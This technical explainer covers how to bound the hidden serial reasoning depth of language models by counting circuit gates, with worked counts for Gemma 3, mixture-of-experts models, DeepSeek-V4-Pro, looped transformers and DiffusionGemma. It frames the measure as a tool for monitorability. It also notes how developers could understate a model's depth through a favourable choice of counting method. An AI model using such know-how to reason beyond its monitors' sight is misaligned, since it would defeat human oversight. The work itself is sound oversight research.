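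When the output table is small and the sums are long, the table has too few tiles to fill the GPU. Programmers can then use split-K, in which several blocks each add up part of the same sum and a second kernel adds the partial sums.

In most systems, the model's next operation runs in a separate kernel, which reads the finished results from main memory. A forward pass therefore works much like a series of BSP supersteps, with the end of each kernel as the barrier. *We Bought the Whole GPU* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, reports that ordinary systems divide a forward pass into dozens or hundreds of kernels, and that the chip does no useful work while each one starts up and shuts down. *Writing A Megakernel For LLM Decode*, one programmer's work log, reports that a vector of 2 to 6 kilobytes went to main memory and back 17 times per layer.

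Developers also spread large models over several GPUs. If two chips each hold half of the weights for a dot product, each computes a partial sum, and the chips must exchange and add these sums before the next step can use the result. A circuit diagram shows the connection between the chips as an ordinary wire. Hazy Research assigned some threads to communication between chips so that others could start on the next instruction.

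### A tree of 11 levels and a chain of 72 accumulations

The depth-bound calculation assumes that a network adds 1,152 products in a tree with 11 levels. The actual number of dependent additions depends on how many products a tensor core adds to its running total in one step. NVIDIA documents little of this, so Khattak and Mikaitis (*Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, 2025) worked it out by feeding the chips specially chosen numbers and comparing the results with software models. For 16-bit inputs, the V100 adds four products per step, the A100 eight, and the newer H100 and B200 sixteen.

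| How the 1,152 products are added | Dependent additions |
|---|---|
| one at a time | 1,151 |
| V100, 4 products per step | 288 |
| A100, 8 products per step | 144 |
| H100 or B200, 16 products per step | 72 |
| H100, with the sum split into four parts | 21 |
| balanced tree | 11 |

The row for the split sum assumes that each part takes 18 steps and that three more additions combine the four results. The tensor-core rows also count adding a whole group of products as one step. On an H100, each step adds 16 products to the running total. Adding these 17 numbers with two-input additions would take five levels, so the chain of 72 steps could be up to 360 levels deep.

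Yang and colleagues confirmed that the steps form a chain and found where NVIDIA's matrix library, cuBLAS, splits its sums. They chose a row of inputs that made every product zero except 1,024, −1,024 and a tiny number. If 1,024 is added to a running total that already contains the tiny number, rounding removes the tiny number and the final result is zero. If the two large numbers cancel in a separate part of the sum, the tiny number remains in the result. They moved the large pair along a sum of 576 products and found that the library had split the sum into three parts of 192, which makes three chains of 12 steps instead of one chain of 36.

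The long chain of additions in each dot product adds little time because the GPU can work on other dot products while one total is being updated. A tile of 256 × 128 entries contains 32,768 separate dot products, so there is always other work available. Engineers try to keep the arithmetic units busy, and shortening each chain helps with that only if the chip would otherwise run out of work.

GPUs can also add in trees. For sums outside matrix multiplication, each thread usually adds its own numbers in order, and groups of 32 threads then combine their totals in five rounds. Yang and colleagues changed Triton, a widely used compiler, so it could use a balanced tree for the whole sum. In 19 of 27 tests, the resulting kernels ran within 10% of the speed of kernels that could add in any order, and some ran faster.

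### Why the order of a sum changes the result

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The resulting rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions, as the earlier example with 256 showed. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives a more extreme example with eight numbers: 1, 0.01, 0.00001, 0.0000000001 and their negatives. The exact sum is zero, but adding them in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different results, all very close to zero.

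An H100 tensor core adds 16 products to the running total before rounding once, and it rounds by cutting off the extra digits. A balanced tree of two-input additions adds the numbers in a different order and rounds after every addition. The tree and the GPU kernel therefore compute slightly different functions, even though both are correct ways to add the same numbers.

Thinking Machines found that repeating an ordinary matrix multiplication on the same GPU with the same data gives identical results. The results can change when the size of the multiplication changes, because the library may split the sums differently. In one test, the first row of a large multiplication differed by as much as 1,669 from the same row computed alone, in sums whose individual products could be as large as a million. A server processes requests from many users together, so the number of other users can affect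 the answer one user receives.

If these small rounding differences change which token has the highest probability, all the text after that token may be different. Yang and colleagues cite measurements on a 7-billion-parameter model in which changing the number of simultaneous requests or the GPUs could alter accuracy by up to nine percentage points.

A tree that rounds differently doesn't strictly count towards a network's depth, because the definition allows only circuits that compute exactly the same function. In principle, another tree could reproduce the kernel's rounding exactly. A 32-bit running total has about four billion possible values, and adding a group of products maps each possible total to a new one. These mappings can be combined in a tree, like the permutations in the previous section, but each combination would need a table with four billion entries. It is more practical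 to treat the depth bound as applying to a nearly identical model, since nobody has given a reason to think that a different order of addition lets a model reason further.

Occasionally a kernel is wrong. Yang and colleagues rebuilt cuBLAS's order of addition and compared their version with the library's on 110,813 random matrix sizes. The results matched to the last bit in all but 60 cases, and in those 60 cuBLAS had a bug. In a sum of 8,648 products, for example, nine blocks each added up 960 products, and the library left out the last eight.

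### How long one token takes

A GPU generating text for a single user spends most of its time reading the model's weights. Gemma 3 27B has 27 billion weights, which occupy 54 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The fast memory inside the chip is far too small to hold them, so the GPU reads them from main memory again for each token. The AI company Cohere (2026) gives the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes per second. At that rate, reading the weights takes 16 milliseconds, which limits the model to about 62 tokens per second.

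If each gate took three nanoseconds, a chain of 11,662 gates would take 35 microseconds. Reading the weights takes about 460 times as long.

Meanwhile the arithmetic units are mostly idle. NVIDIA calculates that a V100 can do about 139 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. Multiplying a matrix by a single vector needs less than one operation per byte, so the chip uses less than 1% of its arithmetic capacity. Spector, Juravsky and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B* that loading the weights took most of the time when they generated a single text with a small Meta model.

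In published tests, smaller models run more slowly than the memory limit allows. Cohere calculated that an H100 could generate at most about 470 tokens per second with the model it tested, or one every 2.1 milliseconds. The popular serving program vLLM reached 185 tokens per second, 39% of that limit, or one every 5.4 milliseconds. At the same percentage, Gemma 3 27B would take about 41 milliseconds per token. It would probably be faster than that, because a larger model reads more data in each kernel and so loses a smaller share of its time between kernels.

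Some of this delay is avoidable. Spector and colleagues combined the whole forward pass into a single "megakernel". According to a passage quoted in the forum thread *Are there any related works on "megakernel"?*, it used 78% of an H100's memory bandwidth and ran more than 1.5 times as fast as existing systems. *MPK* (2026) reports that building such kernels automatically cuts latency by a factor of up to 1.7 compared with systems that use a separate kernel for each operation.

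Megakernels make a model faster without making its circuit shallower. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 would also halve the time spent reading weights without changing the number of layers. A slow model therefore does not necessarily reason deeply. At three nanoseconds per gate, more than five million gates could run in sequence in 16 milliseconds, so the time per token gives only a very loose upper limit on depth. We also can't tell from the time per token whether a model repeats its layers, because for a single user, reading the same 54 gigabytes of weights twice takes as long as reading 108 gigabytes once.

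A model with a low circuit depth can't necessarily run as fast in practice as its chain of gates would allow. At 35 microseconds per token, the time its chain of gates would take, Gemma 3 27B would generate more than 28,000 tokens per second. Reading the weights that fast would require spreading them over about 460 H100s, which would have to exchange results throughout the forward pass. Assuming 60 layers, two exchanges per layer and five microseconds per exchange, communication alone would take 600 microseconds, or 17 times as long as the chain of gates.

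### Why developers have favoured parallel architectures

During training, the whole text is available in advance, so a transformer can process all the tokens in the first layer at the same time, then all of them in the second layer, and so on. The GPU multiplies a matrix of weights by a matrix of many tokens and can use each weight many times after reading it.

A GPU does more arithmetic for each byte it moves to or from memory when it processes many tokens together. NVIDIA's guide gives figures for multiplying an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix of weights by the tokens' vectors. With one token, the GPU does less than one operation per byte. With 128 tokens it does 124, close to the 139 that a V100 needs to keep its arithmetic units busy. With 8,192 tokens it does 2,730, so arithmetic rather than memory limits its speed.

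A traditional recurrent network can't process a text this way, because each layer needs its own result for the previous token before it can start on the next one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the depth of such a network as O((L + T) log D), where L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the length of the vectors. With 40 layers and 8,192 tokens, the longest chain passes through 8,231 layer computations, compared with 40 in a transformer. If each layer computation needed only one kernel, and starting and stopping it took five microseconds, this overhead would total 41 milliseconds per text for the recurrent network and 0.2 milliseconds for the transformer.

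Developers can train a recurrent network on many texts at once, which keeps the GPU busier by letting it reuse each weight. The steps within each text still have to happen in order. Some newer recurrent designs, such as Mamba and DeltaNet, avoid much of the wait this causes because their updates have a form that GPUs can compute in parallel during training.

A transformer can process the tokens of a known sequence in parallel, which makes it fast to train but also keeps its forward pass shallow. This fits the parallelism tradeoff that Merrill and Sabharwal proposed. The speed advantage mostly applies to training and reading prompts, because a transformer generating text has to finish one token before starting the next.

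GPUs also handle some kinds of depth more efficiently than others. A transformer that runs its layers twice needs about twice as much computation, which takes more time and money, but the GPU can still process all the tokens of a training text together in each run instead of one at a time.

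## Counting the depth of published models gate by gate

Anyone with a full description of Gemma 3 27B can calculate the figure of 11,662 gates on paper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take the circuit that the model's program describes and measure its longest path, which gives their upper limit on the model's serial depth.

An operation that combines more than two numbers becomes a tree of two-input gates. Copying or rearranging numbers takes no gates, because it is only wiring in a circuit.

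These gates are much larger than the logic gates on a chip, which handle single bits. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes many logic gates in sequence, and an exponential takes more. But the length of that sequence is fixed when the number of bits is fixed, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the whole sequence as one level for simplicity.

To find the longest path, an analyst starts from a readable point, such as the last token of the answer, and works backwards. The depth at any operation is its own depth plus the largest depth among the operations that supply its inputs. The analyst stops each path at the next readable point. The largest result from all readable starting points is an upper limit on opaque serial depth.

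### A small network of depth 9

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

A neuron in the first hidden layer has only one input, so it needs one multiplication and one ReLU, for a depth of 2. A neuron in the next layer has four inputs. It does its four multiplications at the same time, adds the products in two levels and applies ReLU, for a depth of 4. The output needs one level of multiplications and two of additions, for a depth of 3. The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, although the network has 47 gates. The weights are also inputs to the circuit, but those of the later layers enter partway along, so their paths to the output are shorter and don't add to the depth.

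### Gemma 3 1B by hand

Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call blocks. Attention covers only the most recent 512 tokens in the 22 sliding blocks and the whole text in the four global blocks. The model's vectors have 1,152 numbers, so adding up a vector takes 11 levels, a linear map takes 12 and a normalisation takes 17.

A sliding block has a depth of 169. Normalisations account for 82 of these levels, because Gemma normalises its vectors before and after attention, before and after the small network, and once more inside attention. A global block has a depth of 151 + 2 log₂ T for a text of T tokens, because attention sums over the tokens twice. At the model's maximum of 32,768 tokens, this depth is 181.

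The remaining steps come before and after the blocks. Looking up a token's vector in a table of 262,144 rows takes 18 levels, since each level halves the number of rows that could still be the right one. Scaling the vector takes one more. After the last block, a normalisation takes 17 levels, and the linear map that scores every possible next token takes 12. The total is

19 + 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 17 + 12 = 4,490.

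Doubling the length of the text adds only eight levels, two for each global block.

Counting the depth of a new architecture gate by gate can take several hours. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro draft their counts from the published code, then checked the results themselves.

### Gemma 3 1B by program

To avoid this work, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a calculator for models programmed in JAX, a Google library for numerical computing. JAX can translate a model into a list of elementary operations. They worked out the depth of each kind of operation in advance, and the calculator searches the list for the longest path. About 75 kinds are enough for Gemma 3. Most either rearrange numbers, at a depth of 0, or change each number separately, at a depth of 1. Seven are reductions, which need trees. If a model uses an unsupported operation, the user has to supply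 that operation's depth by hand.

For Gemma 3 1B the calculator gives 5,728, which is 28% more than the hand count. The calculator measures the circuit as the programmer wrote it, and programmers have little reason to minimise depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a constant added after a sum when it could have been included in the sum's tree of additions. The excess is about 48 levels per block, and most of it probably has other causes, because their hand count has no such constants in Gemma's linear maps.

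Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider 28% a worthwhile trade-off for getting an answer in seconds. The calculator also works directly from the code, which avoids the risk of a person missing a detail of the architecture.

### Gemma 3 1B under Redwood's rules

Sheffield and colleagues arrive at 1,954 for the same model. Their version of the measure, NLS depth, uses more powerful gates, each of which can compute any function that turns two 32-bit values into one. The model's weights are constants built into the gates. Under these rules, the small network above has a depth of 1 instead of 9, because it turns one number into one number, which a single gate can do.

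Large models don't collapse this way because their outputs depend on far more than two numbers. The table compares the two counts for a sliding block of Gemma 3 1B.

| Step | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Sheffield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Normalise the vector | 17 | 0 |
| Prepare vectors for comparison (linear maps) | 12 | 10 |
| Normalise these, mark their positions, scale them | 17 | 0 |
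| Compare pairs of tokens | 9 | 9 |
| Turn the scores into proportions | 11 | 3 |
| Form the weighted sum | 10 | 10 |
| Last linear map of attention | 12 | 10 |
| Normalise and add to the token's vector | 18 | 3 |
| Normalise again | 17 | 0 |
| First linear map of the small network | 12 | 10 |
| Apply a function and multiply | 2 | 2 |
| Second linear map of the small network | 14 | 13 |
| Normalise and add to the token's vector | 18 | 3 |
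| Total | 169 | 73 |

About 86 of the 96 levels saved come from running normalisations alongside other steps. A normalisation multiplies every number in a vector by the same factor, and most of its depth comes from calculating that factor. A linear map gives the same result whether the multiplication comes before or after it. For example, halving 2 and 6 and then adding them gives 4, as does adding them and then halving the sum. A circuit can therefore apply the linear map to the unnormalised vector while it calculates the factor, then multiply at the end. Sheffield and colleagues handle attention's proportions similarly. They form the weighted sum with the raw scores while adding up the scores, then divide once.

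Fusing, which means merging consecutive operations into one gate, saves about seven levels. Multiplying two numbers by fixed weights, adding the products and applying ReLU takes three levels under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' rules and one under Sheffield and colleagues'. Fusing removes the separate multiplication level from each of the four linear maps in the table, and it merges the steps that mark positions and scale the vectors into neighbouring gates.

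Packing saves only two levels. Gemma stores the numbers in its vectors in 16 bits, so two of them fit into one 32-bit value and a gate can read four at once. The first level of a tree that sums 1,152 products then leaves 288 partial sums instead of 576, which makes the tree one level shorter. But two of the linear maps receive 32-bit results, and the circuit needs an extra level to pack them, which cancels the gain.

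The hand count is too high by the one remaining level, because it treats the last linear map of attention as a sum of 1,152 products when the four attention heads supply only 4 × 256 = 1,024 numbers. The split between the other savings is approximate, because some of the rearranged normalisations also rely on fusing.

Under Sheffield and colleagues' rules, a global block has a depth of 79. They count no levels for looking up the first vector and 32 for producing the next token, which includes picking the token with the highest score. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count only as far as computing the scores. The total under Sheffield and colleagues' rules is 22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954.

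Brown-Cohen and colleagues' rules also allow a circuit to postpone the multiplication in a normalisation, which changes the result only by small rounding differences. This would lower their hand count to between 2,200 and 2,500. Most of the gap between 4,490 and 1,954 therefore comes from how hard each team looked for a shallow circuit, and little from the difference in gates.

Nobody knows how far below 1,954 the count could go. It must be at least 15, because an output that depends on 32,768 tokens needs that many levels of two-input gates to connect it to all of them.

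### The Gemma 3 family and a general formula

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the length of the vectors and S the number of tokens. Most of the terms are trees. In each layer, three linear maps add up d products each. A fourth adds up about 4d, because the small network is usually four times as wide as the vectors, and this takes two extra levels. Comparing two tokens over 128 numbers takes seven levels, and attention's weighted sum takes log₂ S. The two extra levels, the seven for comparisons and eight for everything else make up the 17.

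For Gemma 3 1B the formula gives 26 × 76 = 1,976, only 22 more than the detailed count, because some of its errors cancel. The formula treats every layer as attending to the whole text, so it counts three levels too many for each sliding block. It also counts three too few for each global block and leaves out the 32 levels at the end.

The table gives the results for each model in the family at its maximum length, which is about 32,000 tokens for the smallest model and 128,000 for the others. The last column contains the formula's results for the published dimensions.

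| Model | Layers | Vector length | Hand count | Calculator | NLS formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 1,152 | 4,490 | 5,728 | 1,976 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 2,560 | 6,206 | 7,958 | 2,788 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 3,840 | 8,754 | 11,268 | 3,936 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 5,376 | 11,662 | 14,856 | 5,332 |

Under every method, the number of layers has by far the largest effect on depth. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, while doubling the length of the vectors adds four levels to each layer in the formula, or about 5%. The length of the text also has little effect: with vectors of 4,000 numbers, a layer has a depth of 65 for a single token and 95 for a billion.

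### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models replace the small network in each layer with a large set of networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. This mixture-of-experts design lets developers add parameters without a matching increase in computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues tested whether it also changes depth. They programmed a plain model with 28 layers and 64 experts per layer. For each token, the model uses eight experts per layer and 11 billion of its 91 billion parameters.

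The calculator gives 4,096 for this model and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, a dense model (one without experts) that uses a similar number of parameters per token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts models are likely to be shallower than dense ones, but these two models differ in several ways besides the use of experts.

Gemma 3 12B has 48 layers with a depth of 235 per layer, while the mixture-of-experts model has 28 layers with a depth of 146 per layer. Gemma's total depth is 2.75 times as large because it has 1.7 times as many layers and each layer is 1.6 times as deep.

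Normalisations probably explain much of the difference of 88 levels per layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe their model as "vanilla", which suggests that it has the usual two normalisations per layer. Gemma has two more of the same kind and another inside attention, which together add 50 levels per layer in the hand count. Gemma's longer vectors add about five levels. The calculation also used a longer text for Gemma, 128,000 tokens compared with 512 for the model with experts, which adds about four. These differences come to 59 levels by hand, or about 76 if the calculator inflates them as much as it inflates the total.

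Normalisations add almost no depth in Sheffield and colleagues' formula, so the difference per layer between the two models nearly disappears. If both models read 128,000 tokens, the formula gives 78 levels per layer for the model with experts and 82 for Gemma.

Google's next family of models allows a fairer comparison, because it contains both designs. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same arrangement of normalisations for all its models. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* lists 60 layers and vectors of 5,376 numbers for the dense 31B model. The model with experts, 26B-A4B, has 30 layers according to its model card on Hugging Face, and its vectors have 2,816 numbers. At 256,000 tokens, the formula gives 5,220 levels for the dense model and 2,490 for the other, or 87 and 83 per layer, so almost all of the difference comes from the number of layers.

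Splitting a layer into experts doesn't make it shallower. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) lists 128 experts per layer for 26B-A4B, each 704 numbers wide, plus a wider one that every token uses. Adding up 704 products takes 10 levels. A fixed circuit has to include all 128 experts because any of them might be needed, and combining their outputs takes another seven levels, even though most are multiplied by zero. A single dense network as wide as all the active experts combined would need only 13 levels for the same sum.

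Still, models with experts may tend to be shallower in practice. The 26B-A4B model uses 3.8 billion parameters per token, so the closest dense model in its family is E4B, with an effective 4.5 billion. *Primers • Gemma 4* gives E4B 42 layers, 12 more than 26B-A4B. As Sheffield and colleagues point out, a developer who wants more parameters can add layers, widen them or add experts. Adding experts doesn't change the number of layers. But a developer can stack as many layers with experts as without, so a model with experts isn't necessarily shallow.

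### Depth across open models

For standard transformers, the close correlation that Sheffield and colleagues found between depth and number of layers follows almost inevitably from the formula. At 128,000 tokens, a layer has a depth of 74 if the vectors have 1,024 numbers and 90 if they have 16,384. Two models with the same number of layers therefore can't differ much in depth unless one has unusual layers, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3 do. The correlation confirms that counting gates agrees with counting layers where both are possible, but it isn't separate evidence that either count measures a model's ability to reason.

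Sheffield and colleagues also found that depth has grown roughly as the 0.26 power of the number of active parameters. At this rate, a model with ten times as many active parameters is about 1.8 times as deep, and a model twice as deep has about 14 times as many. The Gemma 3 family fits this trend fairly well. The trend predicts that the 27B model is 2.4 times as deep as the 1B model, and by the hand counts it is 2.6 times as deep.

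Sheffield and colleagues use the trend, in which depth grows as roughly the fourth root of active parameters, to estimate how fast depth would grow if developers kept building standard transformers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, reports that the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold per year. According to the Chinchilla scaling laws, published in 2022, developers get the best results when active parameters grow as the square root of that computing power. Depth would then grow as the eighth root of computing power, or about 22% per year, and double every three to four years. Sheffield and colleagues allow that the best designs might deepen somewhat faster.

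No open model in Sheffield and colleagues' survey that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000. Gemma 3 27B has a depth of about 5,300 on this scale, whereas Brown-Cohen and colleagues' hand count gave 11,662. Commercial developers don't publish the dimensions of their closed models, but Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any had more than twice the depth of the deepest open model.

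A model that reasons in its internal vectors for many passes would be far outside this range. If Gemma 3 1B could do this for a thousand passes without producing readable text, its NLS depth would be nearly two million. Small differences between counting methods don't matter for detecting a change this large, but they matter more for looped models, which may be only two or three times as deep as ordinary ones.

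### The lookup-table objection

Both definitions use the shallowest circuit that computes a model's function, and that circuit might work nothing like the model. In principle, someone could run a model on every possible prompt, store the answers in a table and use the table instead. The hand count of Gemma 3 1B includes a small table like this, with 262,144 rows, which turns a token into a vector at a depth of 18.

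For prompts of 100 tokens, a table storing the model's answer to every prompt would need 262,144¹⁰⁰ rows, which is 2¹⁸⁰⁰. Finding the right row would take about 1,800 levels, however long the model took to produce the answer. Suppose a model with a depth of 4,490 per pass reasons in its internal vectors for a thousand passes. The longest chain in the whole computation has about 4.5 million gates, yet the table computes the same function with a depth of about 1,800. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it unreasonable to deny that such a model does sophisticated serial reasoning merely because someone could have stored its answers.

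Liu, Preechakul and colleagues note on the web page for their serial scaling hypothesis that a shallow network with enough units can represent almost any function. Theorists limit the size of circuits to prevent this.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' polynomial limit rules out exponentially growing tables only across a family of ever larger models. It sets no maximum table size for a single model, because any number is smaller than some power of the parameter count. If a model has a billion parameters, 2¹⁸⁰⁰ is less than the 61st power of that count.

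Sheffield and colleagues make this criticism and instead set a fixed limit of 10²⁶ gates. They estimate that this is about a million times as many as current frontier models need. They would raise the limit if necessary, such as to analyse a large group of communicating agents. With Gemma's vocabulary, a lookup table within the limit could cover prompts of at most four tokens.

The size limit hardly matters for ordinary transformers reading long texts. A table for prompts of 32,768 tokens would have a depth of about 590,000, much deeper than the circuit that the model's own program describes. The limit matters for short prompts and for models that reason for a long time without producing readable text.

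A size limit can exclude complete tables but not every artificial shortcut. For example, a circuit might store the answers to only some parts of a problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some cases. They suggest that anyone using the measure for practical decisions should consider only circuits that experts judge "natural" or "reasonable". This would keep the count closer to what the model does, but experts could disagree about what is natural, such as whether a circuit may postpone normalisations when the model's program does not.

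Sheffield and colleagues are less worried, because complexity theorists doubt that making a circuit moderately larger can, in general, make it much shallower. They also rule out training a shallower model to reach the same benchmark scores and reporting its depth instead. Their circuits may differ from the original model in rounding or the order of additions, but not in ways that materially change its behaviour.

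### Reporting depth as a ratio

Even without artificial circuits, a company could make its model look shallow by choosing a favourable counting method. If it used every shortcut in Sheffield and colleagues' count for its own model and the automatic calculator's figure for a public one, the public model would appear almost three times as deep even if the two were identical. Outsiders who can't see the architecture wouldn't know how much of the difference came from the method.

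Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) therefore recommends that AI companies report a model's depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth. Each company would publish its method and apply it to both models, including any circuit shortcuts. Outside evaluators would verify the result. Interviews with employees and a channel for whistleblowers might be enough for this, without access to the architecture.

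The three methods can agree closely on the relative depth of similar models, such as those in the Gemma 3 family. The 27B model is 2.60 times as deep as the 1B model by hand, 2.59 times by calculator and 2.70 times by the NLS formula, although the three methods' absolute figures for each model differ by a factor of almost three.

Ratios are less reliable when the architectures differ. Gemma 3 12B is 2.75 times as deep as the mixture-of-experts model according to the calculator, but only 1.8 times as deep according to the formula when both models read 128,000 tokens. The ratio depends on how much depth each method assigns to a normalisation, because Gemma has more of them. Nobody outside OpenAI can reproduce Pachocki's ratio to GPT-4, because the company has published neither GPT-4's architecture nor the method of counting.

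## Architectures for which the depth count is disputed

Counting gates ranks standard transformers sensibly because they all consist of the same few parts. Some newer models contain parts that lengthen the longest path without obviously helping the model to reason. Others pass unreadable results from one token to the next. People who agree on the depth of every gate can still disagree by a factor of a thousand about the opaque depth of such a model.

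### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and other long chains of cheap steps

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 61 layers. Each layer twice runs the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, which rescales a square table of positive numbers until every row and every column adds up to 1. It divides each row by its sum, then each column by its sum, and repeats. For example, if the rows are (1, 3) and (1, 1), dividing each row by its sum gives (0.25, 0.75) and (0.5, 0.5). Dividing each column by its sum then gives (0.33, 0.6) and (0.67, 0.4). The rows now add up to 0.93 and 1.07, so they need rescaling again. Each rescaling depends on the previous one, so the algorithm takes many serial steps but does very little arithmetic.

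Under Sheffield and colleagues' rules, one run of the algorithm has a depth of 100. Two runs in each of 61 layers contribute 100 × 2 × 61 = 12,200 levels, which they call the dominant term in the model's depth. They also write that without these runs the deepest remaining path is 25% shorter, and they don't reconcile the two figures. Simple subtraction can't explain them, because if removing 12,200 levels shortened the path by 25%, the total would be 48,800, and no open model in their survey that reasons in text exceeds 17,000.

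Both figures can be right if other work of similar depth runs alongside the algorithm. Suppose a computation splits into two branches that later rejoin, one 100 levels deep and the other 70. Removing the deeper branch shortens the longest path by 30 levels, not 100. If DeepSeek's total is between 12,200 and 17,000 levels, a 25% saving is 25 to 35 levels for each of the 122 runs. The remaining path would still have at least 150 levels per layer, compared with 74 to 90 for a standard layer reading 128,000 tokens, so the algorithm would account for only part of the model's unusual depth.

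Sheffield and colleagues regard the 12,200 levels as a flaw in their definition. Each run takes in only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so training cannot make it compute anything but a rescaling. The runs also involve almost no computation. If each run repeats its corrections 20 times, all 122 together take about 137,000 additions and divisions per token, while Gemma 3 27B does roughly 54 billion operations per token.

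The simplest remedy is to exclude such steps case by case. A company that keeps its architecture secret could justify an exclusion by disclosing only the number of operations and learned parameters in those steps.

Gates with 256-bit inputs would also remove most of the problem. Two such inputs can hold exactly 16 numbers of 32 bits, so the gates could read the whole table and apply every correction in one step. But under the current rules the model's weights are built into the gates, so a wide gate could also absorb an entire learned component with few inputs and outputs, unless Sheffield and colleagues treated the weights as inputs. Larger tables would still need wider gates, with 1,024-bit inputs for an 8 × 8 table.

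Their third suggestion is to weight each path by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it involves, so that a long chain of trivial steps counts for little. They have not worked out a formula. One difficulty is that steps involving little arithmetic can matter. Composing 1,024 permutations in order takes only 1,023 table look-ups, yet a model of fixed depth probably can't compose sequences of every length.

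The depth counts for Google's Gemma 4 family contain a similar artefact. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, the automatic calculator gives 21,235 levels for the 26B-A4B model and 13,750 for the 31B model, although the 31B model has twice as many layers. The 26B-A4B program sorts tokens so that each expert can process its own tokens together, then restores the original order. A circuit could skip the sort, which is only there for efficiency, but the calculator can't detect this and counts every step.

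### Mamba, DeltaNet and Kimi-K3

When software runs a Mamba model one token at a time, a million-token text takes a chain of a million memory updates in each layer. But a computer can also work out these updates in parallel. Each update multiplies a number h in the memory by a factor and adds another number, and neither the factor nor the added number depends on h. A computer can therefore combine two updates without first computing h. For example, if one update turns h into 2h + 1 and the next multiplies that by 3 and adds 4, together they turn h into 6h + 7. This combining is associative, so a computer can combine a million updates in a tree, which takes 20 rounds of two levels each.

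DeltaNet models keep a table of numbers as their memory and partly erase old entries before writing new ones. Each update multiplies the table by a matrix, so each round of the tree requires a matrix multiplication. For a 128 × 128 table, a round takes about nine levels and a million tokens take about 180, roughly twice the depth of an entire standard transformer layer. Sheffield and colleagues count the parallel version in both cases because their definition depends on the function a model computes, not on how its software runs. They describe the resulting increase in depth as moderate.

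Kimi-K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses a variant of DeltaNet and has considerably more depth per layer than standard transformers. Unlike DeepSeek's rescaling, its updates depend on learned weights, and a recurrent memory can do some things that are hard for attention, such as computing parity in Steifer's proof. But the shortcut exists only because the update is simple. The model can't apply an arbitrary function to its memory between one token and the next, and a layer's memory never reaches the layers below. Sheffield and colleagues consider Kimi-K3 somewhat concerning, though probably less so than a model that reached the same depth by stacking layers, but this is their judgement and not a test result.

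### Looped transformers

If a looped transformer has 20 layers outside the repeated block and 20 inside it, and runs the block four times, each token passes through 100 layers in sequence. Few people dispute this way of counting. Arike (2026), in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, agrees with a commentator who posts as thebes that monitoring a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder than monitoring a 64-layer model. Arike guesses that the looped model may be slightly easier to monitor, because using the same weights twice restricts what it can compute.

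The disagreement is about how far developers can increase the number of loops. The research model Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, averaged 32 loops in training and could run 64 afterwards. Later and larger models have used fewer. Ouro uses four, and Loopie, with 20 billion parameters, uses two. These figures come from a survey that Arike had an AI model write, and Arike had not read most of the papers. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) also report in *Attention Latent Feedback* that Inkling 2 Mini, from Thinking Machines Lab, runs its middle layers three times.

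Arike's survey also describes experiments in which small looped models got worse between three and six loops and collapsed at nine. A modified version could train with twelve. A depth count for 64 loops therefore applies only if the model still works with that many loops.

The count changes much more if loops share stored results, because early runs for one token can then use results from late runs for the previous token. If a model runs its block eight times per token but has room to store the results of only four runs, each new token can add four runs to the chain. Over 10,000 tokens, the chain could reach 40,000 runs, even though each token goes through the block only eight times. Sheffield and colleagues therefore count the depth of this variant as growing in proportion to the number of tokens.

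A model would still have to learn to use this long chain, although the depth bound is the same whether or not it does. If developers share the stored results only after training, to save memory, then training never rewarded the model for passing reasoning along that chain.

### DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma starts with a canvas of 256 random tokens and revises all of them together in up to 48 steps, instead of writing one token at a time. Between steps it passes on the current tokens and a vector for each position. The vector is an average of the vectors for all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if the model gives "cat" a probability of 70% and "dog" 30%, the vector is 0.7 times the one for "cat" plus 0.3 times the one for "dog". Once the canvas is finished, the model adds it to the prompt and starts another.

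The calculator's results for texts of 256,000 tokens are:

| Model | Upper limit on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma, if what passes between steps is readable | 23,571 |
| DiffusionGemma, if it is unreadable | 608,016 |

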